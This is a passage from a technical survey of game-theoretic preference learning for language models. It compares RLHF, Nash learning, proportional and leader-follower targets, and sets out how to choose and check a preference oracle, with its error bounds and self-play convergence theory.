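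Standard RLHF does worse with a KL limit because its scores depend on which comparisons are common. In an example adapted from their proof, with β = 10, nearly everyone values answer c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but two people in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because its few supporters nearly always choose it. If c appears in the data about 22,000 times as often as a or b, the reward model learns about a and b almost entirely from their comparisons with c, and it scores b higher. This does no harm as long as the policy can choose c. But if the reference model almost never produces c, the KL limit forces a choice between a and b, and RLHF picks b, which has about one five-hundredth of a's average utility. Nash learning picks a because it uses the direct comparison between the two, which a wins 73% of the time.

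The case is contrived, since the compared answers hardly resemble what the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the reference model. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion may be unbounded, even for fixed β.

The guarantee for Nash learning also holds with a KL penalty. The regularised equilibrium achieves the same fraction of the best average utility among policies that are no further from the reference model than it is. This guarantee is weaker if all those policies are poor.

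### Narrow majorities and proportional shares

A maximal lottery gives a Condorcet winner all the probability, however narrow its majorities. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that with two answers, a tiny change in support around 50% takes an answer from never appearing to always appearing. The win rate barely changes, because either answer wins about half the time. A KL penalty makes the jump less abrupt, but without one, nearly half of the users always get the answer they like less.

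An election has to choose one person for an office, but a language model can give different users different answers. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) argues more generally that well-known results about voting don't apply directly to RLHF because the two settings differ.

One alternative is preference matching, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024. When the Bradley-Terry formula describes the preferences, the matching policy gives answer a with probability

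π(a) = exp(r(a)) / Σ_b exp(r(b))

With two answers, these shares equal the win probabilities, so a 51% majority gets its answer 51% of the time. That seems fair if the answers express different values. But with the poor, fair and good answers from the first section, the exponentials are 1, 2 and 9, so the policy would give the poor answer one time in twelve. Always giving the good answer would serve nearly everyone better.

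In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask which of these properties a preference game can have. They replace the payoff P(a ≻ b) with Ψ(P(a ≻ b)), where Ψ can be almost any function, and study the first player's equilibrium policies. They assume that no two different answers tie.

- The game always selects a Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t above ½ and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½.
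- The game never leaves the Smith set (Smith consistency) if and only if, in addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for all t. This assumes that Ψ has no jump at ½.

These conditions are mild, and the log odds, log(t/(1 − t)), satisfy both. Shi and colleagues also treat an imperfect preference oracle as a kind of Ψ. An oracle with inaccurate win probabilities still leads to the Condorcet winner if it correctly identifies which answer the majority prefers in every pair and gives each answer a probability of 1/2 against itself.

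Smith-consistent games also mix several answers whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, had already proved this for the ordinary game and showed that the mixture contains at least three answers. They describe this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences without explicit regularisation.

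That claim needs a qualification, because the mixture does not follow the sizes of the groups. Take three groups of users:

| Group | Share | Ranking | Probability of its favourite in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | A, B, C | 60% |
| 2 | 35% | B, C, A | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | C, A, B | 30% |

The smallest group gets its favourite three times as often as the second-largest group does. Group size matters only because it affects the three head-to-head contests.

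Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff Ψ makes the matching policy the unique equilibrium for every set of scores. Part of this is immediate, since Bradley-Terry preferences without ties always have a Condorcet winner, and any game that selects it gives the other answers zero probability. Their theorem also rules out every payoff that is a fixed smooth function of the ratio between two answers' target probabilities, with a single constant payoff when an answer is compared with itself.

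The theorem does not apply if the payoff may depend on n, the number of possible answers. One such payoff gives answer a −π(b)/π(a) against a different answer b, and n − 1 against itself, where π is the target policy. Against any fixed answer b, the target policy then earns −(n − 1) · π(b) from the other answers and (n − 1) · π(b) from b itself, for a total of zero. For a language model, n is enormous and unknown, so this payoff is of little practical use.

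The impossibility applies to games without a penalty term. Xiao and colleagues achieve preference matching by slightly modifying the RLHF objective. This is plausible given the formula for the best KL-penalised policy. If the reference model gave every answer the same probability and τ were 1, that policy would match preferences exactly.

### Estimating shares from comparisons

Kim and colleagues look for shares that follow the number of people who rank each answer first. Random dictatorship does this perfectly, but requires information that pairwise comparisons may not contain. If half the population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair ties. Every pair also ties if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, even though half the population now ranks B first and nobody did in the first case.

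Comparisons do limit how large each group's share can be. Everyone who ranks A first prefers it to every other answer, so A's share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest win probability against any of them. Kim and colleagues calculate this ceiling for every answer and make the policy proportional to the ceilings. In the table above, the ceilings are 45%, 35% and 20%, so the policy matches the groups' shares exactly. In the colour example, the policy gives blue 60% and red 40%, which again matches the voters' first choices. When the ceilings add up to more than one, the policy may give a group less than its share, but never less than that share divided by the sum of the ceilings.

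No rule can guarantee every group some fraction of its share and also always select a Condorcet winner, because always selecting the winner gives other groups' favourites no probability. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually concentrates the policy on the answer with the highest ceiling. At the extreme of this setting, the method becomes the Simpson-Kramer rule, which selects Condorcet winners.

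They tested the trade-off with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Against a film chosen uniformly at random, RLHF won 77.8% of comparisons and Nash learning 77.1%, but each left at least one group with no chance of seeing its favourite. The proportional method won only 59.9%, but gave every group at least 49% of its share on average. Misreporting its preferences raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under a moderately concentrated version of the proportional method.

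The evidence on language models is more limited. One test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and invented preferences about colours. The fully proportional version won 61.6% of comparisons with the starting model, and a more concentrated version won 84.3%. The worst-served group got about 9% of its share in the proportional version and almost nothing in the concentrated one. The trade-off was much weaker in a second test on ordinary prompts, perhaps because GPT-4.1 had to guess which group each response suited. Neither test included a Nash method.

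Using information about users can avoid part of the conflict. Suppose half of the users value only A and the other half only B, each at 1. Any lottery between A and B that is the same for everyone has an average utility of ½, but a policy that depends on the user's type can reach 1. Brodkey and colleagues train such a policy from one comparison per user, for groups that developers define in advance and that may overlap. Each group gets the same worst-case guarantee, a distortion of about β/2 for large β, relative to the best single lottery for that group. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite and the KL limit permits it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

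An experiment tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings to measure the outcome. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with Nash learning. However, a language model can produce far more than four possible texts, and the method requires knowing each user's groups during training and afterwards.

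### When a random answer is acceptable

For matters of taste, such as a name for a cat or the opening of a story, drawing at random from popular answers does little harm, and users may welcome the variety. A user who dislikes the result can ask again.

The decision is harder for questions about contested values. There is a good argument for randomising when majority preferences form a cycle, because a majority would prefer some other answer to any fixed one developers choose, whereas no single answer beats the lottery on average. But each user sees only one draw, so the balance exists only across users. Someone who asks about assisted dying and gets an argument for one side can't tell that the next user may get the other. A response that sets out the main positions is also an option, and if most people prefer it to each one-sided answer, the lottery can choose it every time instead of randomising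 between the sides.

Factual questions need a different target. If 60% of judges prefer a popular misconception to the correct answer and no other answer beats it, the lottery gives the misconception every time. If the judges' mistakes make the majority preferences cyclic, the lottery may choose at random between correct and incorrect answers. Developers need to check correctness independently, and can then use comparisons to help choose the clearest correct answer.

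Averages are even less suitable for safety. If a lottery gives dangerous instructions with probability 1/6, someone who asks ten times has an 84% chance of getting them at least once, however well the lottery does in comparisons. It makes more sense to exclude unacceptable answers first and then find a maximal lottery among the rest.

Developers who want a predictable answer can also keep a scalar score and change how they fit it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that Bradley-Terry training and broad generalisations of it fail basic axioms of voting theory, and develops other ways to learn a reward function with strong axiomatic guarantees. A scalar score still cannot represent cyclic preferences, however it is fitted.

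### A leader and a follower

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, object to the lottery's randomness where consistency and reliability are critical. They change the game so that the players move in turn. A Leader gives an answer, then a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. The Leader is trained to give an answer that compares well with the Follower's. Without KL penalties, this amounts to the Simpson-Kramer rule, which picks the answer whose worst defeat is smallest, so the Leader need not randomise.

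With the three groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, the Leader always gives A, because A wins 45% of the time even against C, its strongest opponent. The Follower responds to A with C, to C with B and to B with A. A user who keeps asking for improvements therefore sees all three answers in three steps. With three independent draws from the maximal lottery, a member of the 35% group would have only a 27% chance of seeing their favourite, B, at least once.

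Pásztor and colleagues work out the case of three equal groups. There the chance that a user has seen their favourite is:

| Answers seen | Maximal lottery | Leader, then Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 67% |
| 3 | 70% | 100% |

Part of the advantage comes from avoiding repeats. A lottery that never showed the same answer twice would do equally well in this small example, though it is hard to say when two texts from a language model count as different answers. The Follower also learns from the preferences of the whole population, so it has no information about what this user disliked.

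The Simpson-Kramer rule can pick an answer outside the Smith set, such as option d in the previous section. A user who reads only the Leader's response would get an answer that loses to every member of that set.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the Leader was about even with a model trained by Nash learning, winning 50.3% of comparisons judged by a preference model. The Follower's revisions beat the Nash model's answers 59.4% of the time and the Leader's own answers 60.5% of the time. Asking the Nash model to improve its own answers did not help, since the revisions won only 49.3% of the time. This suggests that training for revision matters, though each revision requires generating a second response.

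A larger test used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers and scores are adjusted for length, the starting model scored 8.8%, the Leader 35.0% and the Follower 44.6%. On IFEval, which checks whether responses follow precise instructions, the starting model scored 67.5%, the Leader 71.7% and the Follower 61.9%. A revision that judges prefer may therefore follow the user's instructions less closely.

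### Choosing a target for the situation

The choice can differ between prompts within the same model, provided developers can tell the kinds of prompt apart.

| Situation | Suitable target |
|---|---|
| People want much the same thing and have similar stakes | Maximal lottery, which will often be a single answer |
| Taste differs and users can ask again | Maximal lottery, or a Leader and a Follower |
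| Values conflict and each view should appear in line with its support | Proportional shares, or one answer that sets out the main views |
| Some users have far more at stake | Average utility, if reliable ratings exist |
| Known groups of users want different things | A separate lottery for each group, or a joint policy if the groups overlap |
| The question has a correct answer | Correct answers only, with comparisons to choose among them |
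| Some answers are dangerous | Maximal lottery over the answers that remain after excluding them |

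## Choosing and testing the preference oracle

Self-play finds a maximal lottery for the oracle's preferences. If the oracle favours long answers, a better algorithm only makes the model more long-winded. The choice of oracle therefore determines whose preferences the policy is trained to satisfy, and the oracle's errors limit how good the policy can be.

### Four kinds of oracle

Human raters are the most direct source of preferences, but they are too slow for a training run. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. Five answers make ten pairs, so human raters would need to give about 600,000 verdicts to compare them all, which would take 10,000 hours at a minute each. Because the answers come from the current policy, training would have to pause while the raters worked. The recruited raters may also have different preferences from the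 model's users.

A trained pairwise model reads the prompt and both answers and estimates the probability that one answer beats the other. Chen and colleagues used PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters. Generating and judging the answers for one of their three training rounds took about 49 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Such a model imitates the preferences of whoever supplied its training comparisons and may fail on answers unlike those it has seen.

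One design for a pairwise model appears in Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*. It represents each answer a by a list of numbers, φ(a), and sets

P(a ≻ b) = σ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)), with Θᵀ = −Θ

Here σ is the logistic function and Θ is a learned matrix. Swapping a and b reverses the sign inside the brackets, so the two win probabilities add to 1. The model can also express cycles. Suppose each φ is a point on a circle and Θ is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The number in the brackets is then the sine of the angle from a to b. Three answers spaced evenly around the circle form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time.

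A prompted language model needs no preference data, and developers can change its criteria by rewriting the prompt. Its verdicts depend on its training and the wording of the prompt, so they don't represent the preferences of any identifiable group of people. Answer length is also known to bias them. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers of 20 language models and correlated the resulting ranking with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. The rank correlation was 85.4%, and correcting for answer length raised it to 96.4%. These figures measure agreement about the ranking of whole models, and agreement about single pairs of answers may be much lower.

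The cheapest option is a scalar reward model combined with a formula such as Bradley-Terry, because it scores each answer only once.

| Oracle | Cost | Main source of error | Whose preferences | Can express cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | High | Haste, unrepresentative recruits | The raters' | Yes, as a group |
| Trained pairwise model | Low once trained | Unfamiliar answers | Those in its training data | Yes |
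| Prompted language model | One or more calls per pair | Answer order, length | No identifiable group's | Yes |
| Scalar reward model | One score per answer | Unfamiliar answers, forced ranking | Those in its training data, averaged | No |

### Self-play on a scalar reward

Self-play on a scalar score has the same target as reward maximisation, as noted in the first section. To see why, suppose P(a ≻ b) = F(r(a) − r(b)), where F is strictly increasing and F(0) = ½. Let c be the only answer with the highest score. Then r(c) − r(b) is positive for every other answer b, so P(c ≻ b) is above ½ and c is the Condorcet winner. The only maximal lottery always gives c, and so does the policy with the highest average score. If several answers share the top score, the maximal lotteries are the mixtures of those answers, and they all maximise the average score too.

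The two methods also rank the answers in the same order throughout training, because answer a beats a policy π with probability Σ_b π(b) · F(r(a) − r(b)), which rises with r(a). They can still reach different policies under a KL penalty of the same strength, because win rates stay between 0 and 1, which limits the influence of an extreme score. But self-play cannot recover any preference that the scores leave out.

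Liu and colleagues prove the result for the Bradley-Terry case. They also show that, without ties, scores can reproduce the direction of every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycles.

In the experiment by Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o gave each training answer a scalar rating. Such ratings cannot express cycles, so the experiment's gains don't show how self-play handles them. Munos and colleagues trained a network on pairs of answers, Chen and colleagues used PairRM, and Shen and colleagues and Cao and colleagues each had a judge compare answers directly. These oracles can express cycles, though they may rarely do so.

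Several reward models can together represent a cycle if developers average their win probabilities. For example, with one reward model for each of the three people in the first section, the averaged probabilities can reproduce the group's cycle. Averaging the models' scores would instead produce a single ranking.

### Cycles among human raters

How much the choice matters depends on how common cycles are. Liu and colleagues calculate this for m raters who each rank n answers without ties. In their main model, the Luce model, each answer i has a weight λ_i between two fixed positive bounds. A rater puts answer i first with probability λ_i divided by the sum of all the weights, then chooses second place in the same way from the remaining answers, and so on. The raters choose independently.

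With n answers and three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as n^(−1/2) with three raters and n^(−2/3) with five, so a hundred times as many answers would make a Condorcet winner about 10 times less likely with three raters and about 22 times less likely with five. Cycles are less common among few answers. When Liu and colleagues divided a population at random among the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle.

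These results are weaker evidence against reward models than they seem. In the Luce model, a randomly chosen rater ranks i above j with probability λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j). That is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores log λ_i, so the population the raters come from has no cycles. The cycles arise because a small panel judges a growing number of answers, many of them close in quality, and its majorities sometimes differ from the population's by chance. The cycles are real if the panel's members are the only people whose preferences count, but if the panel represents a larger public, they are sampling error and a reward model should smooth them away.

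The fixed bounds on the weights also matter because they rule out a case where a few good answers compete with an endless supply of gibberish, which is closer to the set of all texts that a language model could write. Liu and colleagues mention that Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard found cyclic preferences in real data in 2001, but their own probabilities come from a model of rankings, not from counts of raters' verdicts on language-model answers.

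### Cycles in language-model judges

Xu and colleagues made direct counts for language-model judges, using the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval and existing answers from the 20 models. Their judges were GPT-4 Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it assigned to each answer.

They chose four sets of three models and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences were inconsistent. Their main count treats any win probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. A second count does not allow for near-ties, so it effectively includes only strict cycles.

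| Quality of the three models | GPT-4 Turbo, strict cycles | GPT-4 Turbo, tie band | GPT-3.5 Turbo, strict cycles | GPT-3.5 Turbo, tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps | 0.25% | 3.98% | 1.12% | 21.37% |
| One clearly best, two close | 1.24% | 5.96% | 0.25% | 22.48% |
| Two close, one clearly worst | 0.99% | 3.98% | 1.86% | 22.86% |
| All close | 2.86% | 8.45% | 1.99% | 20.87% |

The strict counts are the relevant ones for self-play. With the tie band, even a judge that follows a scalar score can look inconsistent. If a beats b with probability 0.52 and b beats c with probability 0.52, then a beats c with probability 0.54 under the Bradley-Terry formula. The band turns this into two ties and a win, which Xu and colleagues count as non-transitive.

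Most of the strict cycles also depended on the order of the answers. When all three models were close, GPT-4 Turbo produced 23 cycles. One was among the 217 instructions on which swapping the order never changed its preference, and the other 22 were among the remaining 588. This suggests that stable cycles were very rare for this judge, though self-play compares answers from a single policy, which may be closer in quality than answers from different models.

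Asking the judge to reason before its verdict raised the number of instructions with stable verdicts from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47. A checklist of criteria left the number of cycles at 23. When the judge could reason and declare ties, the number of inconsistent preferences rose to 92.

Cycles largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, and they found none among the 20 models' overall win rates. When they used one randomly chosen verdict per pair, a cycle appeared among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus, so noisier judging alone created one.

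### Checks before training

The first check is to show every pair in both orders. Let f(a, b) be the probability that the judge picks a when a comes first. Averaging the two orders gives

P(a ≻ b) = ½ · [f(a, b) + 1 − f(b, a)]

Averaging the judge's preferences over both presentation orders ensures that P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ a) = 1, which the preference game requires. For example, if the judge picks answer a 90% of the time when a comes first, and answer b 70% of the time when b comes first, the average is 60% for a. This judge favours the first position, and averaging removes that advantage if it is equally large for both answers.

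Averaging the verdicts from both orders helps less when the judge is poor. With GPT-4 Turbo, averaging reduced inconsistent preferences by 17% to 44% compared with using one random order, counted with the tie band. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the order changed at least one verdict on over 96% of instructions, and many averages ended up near one half. Developers should record how often the verdict flips, because the average doesn't show this.

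If the judge may declare ties, each counts as half a win, as before. Keeping the resulting probabilities is better than rounding them to wins, losses and ties. In Xu and colleagues' ranking of models, agreement with human votes was 85.4% with unrounded probabilities and 84.4% with wins and losses alone.

The next check is to count cycles among sets of three answers. Longer cycles don't need a separate count because Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, any longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves. Eight answers form 56 sets of three, so if 2.86% of sets were cyclic, a prompt would have 1.6 cyclic sets on average.

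That number should be compared with a baseline, because noisy verdicts can produce apparent cycles. Suppose the true win probabilities are 0.6 for a over b, 0.6 for b over c and 0.69 for a over c. These fit a scalar score, so they contain no real cycle. Yet 22% of such triples look cyclic with one random verdict per pair, and about 4% do with the majority of 25 independent verdicts per pair. Developers can estimate the baseline by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to their data, simulating the same number of verdicts from the fitted model and counting the cycles. Only an excess over this baseline suggests real cycles. If the judge's randomness is switched off, repeating an identical request doesn't provide independent verdicts, so the repeats should vary the wording of the judge's instructions.

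Some real cycles do not affect the target. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. The fourth is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery puts all its probability on it. It is therefore worth counting the prompts that have no Condorcet winner among their sampled answers.

A bad judge can still have a low cycle count. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle. Xu and colleagues suspect that fixed biases of this kind explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's low strict counts. So developers also need to compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with those of the people whose preferences should count.

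### What errors in the oracle cost

Suppose the oracle's win probability P̂(a ≻ b) differs from the true one, P(a ≻ b), by at most ε for every pair. Let p be a maximal lottery for the oracle. Against any policy q, its true win rate is

Σ_a Σ_b p(a) · q(b) · P(a ≻ b) ≥ Σ_a Σ_b p(a) · q(b) · P̂(a ≻ b) − ε ≥ ½ − ε

The first step replaces each true probability with the oracle's, which changes the win rate by at most ε because the weights p(a) · q(b) add up to 1. The second step holds because no policy beats p under the oracle's preferences. So the learned equilibrium wins at least ½ − ε of the time against any opponent under the true preferences, and its exploitability is at most ε.

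The bound limits losses in win rate, but the policy may change completely if a small error reverses a narrow majority. However, if one answer beats every other by a margin of more than ε under the oracle, it is also the true Condorcet winner.

A uniform error bound ε is hard to establish because tests usually measure the average error on existing answers. Suppose the oracle overrates one style of answer by 0.4, and one in a thousand test answers has that style. About 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the flaw adds only 0.0008 to the average error. Training then makes the style more common because the oracle overrates it. Once half of the policy's answers have the style, the average error against an opponent that never uses it is 0.2. The bound must also hold for every possible opponent, including those whose answers no one has compared. Developers therefore need to collect new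 comparisons as the policy changes.

Lee and colleagues show what fresh data can achieve if their bilinear model is correct. They bound the exploitability in the game with a penalty, and the relevant error is the one on the learned policy's own answers. For each of these, let e be the largest possible error in log odds against any opponent the model allows. With the logistic function and a KL penalty of strength τ, their bound becomes

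exploitability ≤ ¼ · (1/(2τ) + 1) · (average of e²)

Squaring greatly reduces the effect of small errors. If e is 0.1 and τ is 0.1, the bound is 0.015. A weaker penalty raises the bound, to 0.13 at τ = 0.01. Lee and colleagues also give a bound that is proportional to e and doesn't depend on τ, which is 0.026 for e = 0.1. Their theorem covers other penalties with similar curvature, so the benefit of squaring isn't limited to KL.

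### Confident verdicts on near-identical answers

Chen and colleagues found that PairRM often gives one answer a decisive win over another that means almost the same thing, when the win probability should be close to one half. They measured similarity by turning each answer into a vector with a separate language model and taking the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Large margins persisted even at similarities above 0.9.

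This matters for SPPO, a self-play method that raises or lowers an answer's log-probability in proportion to its win-rate margin. If two nearly identical answers get margins of +0.45 and −0.45, training pushes their log-probabilities hard in opposite directions, which forces the model to exploit trivial differences between them. Over three rounds of SPPO on Llama-3-8B, the score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, fell from 8.01 to 7.93, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, fell from 31.0% to 29.8%. Both declines are small, and the same model improved on AlpacaEval 2.0 in every round.

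The remedy, S-SPPO, has two parts. One shrinks the margin as the similarity S between two answers rises:

P_c(a ≻ b) = ½ + (1 − S) · (P(a ≻ b) − ½)

A win probability of 0.95 falls to 0.545 when S is 0.9, but only to 0.86 when S is 0.2. The other part adds a term to the training loss that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers. This is meant to keep the model able to tell answers apart when many training margins are close to zero.

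The table shows the scores after three rounds. AlpacaEval gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 38.77% | 39.85% | 7.93 | 29.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO | 40.95% | 46.52% | 8.22 | 31.5% |
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 28.53% | 31.02% | 7.59 | 23.3% |
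| Mistral-7B, S-SPPO | 30.84% | 35.09% | 7.66 | 23.9% |

Before training, the length-adjusted scores were 22.92% for Llama and 17.11% for Mistral, so most of the improvement comes from SPPO itself. Longer answers probably explain part of the larger unadjusted gains. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, S-SPPO raised Llama's adjusted score from 44.79% to 47.46% and its unadjusted score from 46.84% to 52.19%. Shrinking the margins alone gave an adjusted score of 46.16%, and separating the representations alone gave 45.20%. Differences of a point or two may partly be due to chance. Shrinking the margins also makes the updates smaller overall, so a useful control would shrink all margins equally, regardless of similarity.

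S-SPPO adds only about five seconds to each 66-minute round and uses some additional memory. Its similarity measure may miss a crucial difference, such as a minus sign in a proof, in which case the formula weakens the training signal but never reverses it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama scored 78.9% with S-SPPO and 78.2% with SPPO.

Chen and colleagues prove that the adjusted probabilities still add up to 1, because S is the same in both directions, and that the average policy approaches an equilibrium of the adjusted game. The proof adjusts each pair separately, but in the experiments they first compute each answer's average win rate and then shrink it using the similarity between the best and worst answers, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. They also show that the representation term changes the best opponent's win rate by at most 2λM, where λ is the term's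 weight and M is its largest size. They set λ = 1 and M = 1, which makes this limit 2, but a win rate can't change by more than 1 anyway.

The adjusted game has the same Condorcet winner as the original, as long as no S equals 1, because shrinking a margin doesn't change which response wins. In a cycle, however, shrinking a margin can change the lottery. In the earlier cycle with margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the lottery gave b half the time because the margin between a and c was the largest. If a and c have a similarity of 0.9 and the other pairs have none, that margin shrinks from 0.3 to 0.03, and b's probability falls to 9%. This is desirable if the original margin was an error by the oracle, but it distorts the target if people care about the difference between a and c.

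### Planning for uncertainty and bad outcomes

Developers can also choose a training target that allows for errors in the oracle's estimates. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) look for the policy with the best guaranteed result when an adversary chooses both the opponent and the true preferences. They keep the true preferences close to the oracle's estimates by limiting the KL divergence between the true and estimated win probabilities, summed over all pairs, to ρ.

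Suppose the estimated probability that answer a is preferred to answer b is 0.52, and ρ = 0.005, which allows true values from about 0.47 to 0.57. Without a KL penalty on the policy, ordinary self-play always gives a and may win only 47% of the time against b. A policy that gives a 70% of the time and b 30% wins at least 47.9% of the time against either answer, for any true value in that range. However, if 0.52 is exactly right, this mixture loses slightly to a. The guarantee also fails if the true preferences lie outside the allowed set, so it depends heavily on the choice of ρ.

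Finding the robust policy exactly is computationally hard in general, so Ahmed and colleagues solve a simplified game with four players: the policy, its opponent, the adversarial preferences and a variable that weights departures from the estimates. After T steps, the average policy is within a constant times 1/√T of that game's equilibrium, under conditions that include a strong enough penalty. They report that the robust policy had a better worst case than Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' algorithm, on every prompt in their small tabular tests. In summarisation, outside language-model judges preferred the robust policy in five of six configurations.

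Even when the oracle is accurate, an average win rate can hide bad outcomes. Suppose one answer wins 55% of the time against every answer an opponent might give. Another wins 90% of the time against three-fifths of the opponent's answers and 10% against the rest, for an average of 58%, so ordinary self-play rewards it more. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) replaces the average with a risk measure, such as the average over the worst fifth of cases. The first answer then scores 55% and the second 10%.

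Horwitz and colleagues prove that a single model playing against itself can still find the equilibrium, which is unique with a KL penalty. Their main analysis applies the risk measure to the opponent's answers. Protecting a minority of users requires applying it to groups of raters instead, which their framework also allows. They report better safety results with no statistically significant loss in win rate.

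Without a KL penalty, a Condorcet winner c remains the target after this change. If the opponent always answers c, its answer isn't random, so the risk measure equals the ordinary win probability and no other answer does better than c. The risk measure can change the target when the equilibrium is a mixture.

### How many comparisons are enough

Estimating every win probability separately takes many votes. Eight answers to a prompt make 28 pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 1,400 independent votes per pair are enough to estimate all 28 probabilities to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. That is about 39,000 votes for one prompt, and the next training round produces new answers that need new votes.

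A model that generalises between answers needs far fewer votes per pair. Lee and colleagues analyse a learner that repeatedly fits the bilinear model, plays the equilibrium of its current estimate and collects another comparison. With a fixed penalty, the total exploitability of its policies over T comparisons grows no faster than (log T)², so their bound on the average shrinks almost in proportion to 1/T. Without the benefit of the penalty, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons instead of slightly more than twice as many.

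These rates don't give a practical estimate of how many comparisons a language model would need. The faster bound grows with the fourth power of d, the number of features that describe an answer, so a thousand features would multiply it by a trillion. The analysis also assumes that the features are known and that the available answers vary enough in every direction to estimate the whole matrix Θ. For high-dimensional problems, Lee and colleagues propose collecting all the comparisons first and then committing to one policy. If Θ has a simple structure and the answers are varied enough, the resulting bound depends mainly on that structure instead of d, but the average exploitability shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T.

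## The basic self-play update and why its average converges

Once developers have chosen an oracle, they need a rule for how much more likely each winning response should become. A simple rule with a well-understood theory is the multiplicative-weights update, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire applied to games in the 1990s. For one prompt, each round changes the probability of every response y as follows:

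π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t

Here P(y ≻ π_t) is the win rate of y against the current policy, which is the average of P(y ≻ b) over responses b drawn from π_t. The step size η sets how strongly these win rates change the policy, and dividing by Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If a policy gives the poor, fair and good answers from the first section 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, their win rates against it are 44%, 60% and 85%. With η = 1, the next policy gives them 74.9%, 11.0% and 14.1% of the time. Adding the same amount to every win rate changes only Z_t, so the next policy depends only on the differences between win rates. Developers can therefore use margins instead of win rates and get the same policy.

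The update has the same form as the best KL-penalised policy in standard RLHF, except that the win rate replaces the reward, the current policy replaces the reference model, and τ equals 1/η. Each round therefore finds the policy that best trades off beating the current policy against staying close to it.

Swamy and colleagues obtain this update by applying their general method to prompts and responses. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) base SPPO on it, which Chen and colleagues later modified. The theory assumes exact updates, which a real model can only approximate.

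### Regret and the average policy

The theory rests on a quantity called regret, which compares a learner's total score with the best total it could have achieved by giving the same response in every round. In self-play the learner faces its own current policy, so after T rounds

regret = max_y Σ_t P(y ≻ π_t) − Σ_t P(π_t ≻ π_t)

Every policy wins half the time against itself, so the second sum is T/2. A learning rule is called no-regret if its regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows, for every sequence of opponents.

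Now let π̄ be the average policy, the equal mixture of π_1 to π_T. To draw from it, pick one of the T rounds at random and let that round's model write the whole response. (Averaging the models' next-token probabilities would give a different distribution, because it could join the beginning of one model's answer to the end of another's.) The win rate of a fixed response y against π̄ is the average of its win rates against the individual policies. Dividing the regret by T therefore gives

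regret / T = max_y P(y ≻ π̄) − ½

The right side is the exploitability of the average policy, since no opponent can do better than always giving the best single response. So under any no-regret rule, the average policy's exploitability goes to zero.

The older version of this argument uses two learners that train against each other. Freund and Schapire showed that the learners' average policies approach an equilibrium as fast as their regrets shrink. Swamy and colleagues prove by induction that two identical learners stay identical in the preference game, so the second learner is unnecessary. If the learning rule involves random choices, the two imagined learners must use the same random numbers.

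### How many rounds the proof requires

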